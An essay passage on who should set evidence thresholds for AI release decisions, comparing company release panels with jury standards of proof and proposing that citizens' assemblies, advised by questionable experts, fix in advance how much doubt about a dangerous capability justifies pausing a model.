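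Jeffrey's reply works quite well for the release panel's 2% and 20%, since the company can combine either figure with any set of losses. It works less well for the choices behind those figures, such as the cut-off, the length of the trial and whether to count the psychologist's own patients. She can't attach a probability to all of them, but she can report the ones that would change the decision, for example by giving the number of dependent users at both a low and a high cut-off.

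Courts offer a partial model. The law sets how sure a jury must be, with a higher standard for a criminal conviction than for a civil claim, and the jury judges whether the evidence meets it. Jurors still make value judgments when they decide which doubts are reasonable, but they apply a standard that was set before the case.

An assembly or a legislature could set a standard of this kind for AI, such as how much doubt about a dangerous capability should be enough to pause work on a model. It would have to do so in advance, because a citizens' assembly usually takes months, while OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra after a few days of test results and published it the next day. The assembly's members couldn't have checked the attacks that Astra built, but they could later review whether the company had kept to the standard.

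Experts would have to help write the standard, because citizens can't choose a sensible threshold without knowing what the tests can detect. Citizens should be able to question the experts about the judgements behind their figures. On the release panel, the public has no role in choosing the threshold or questioning the experts. The company estimates the losses itself, including those its users would bear.
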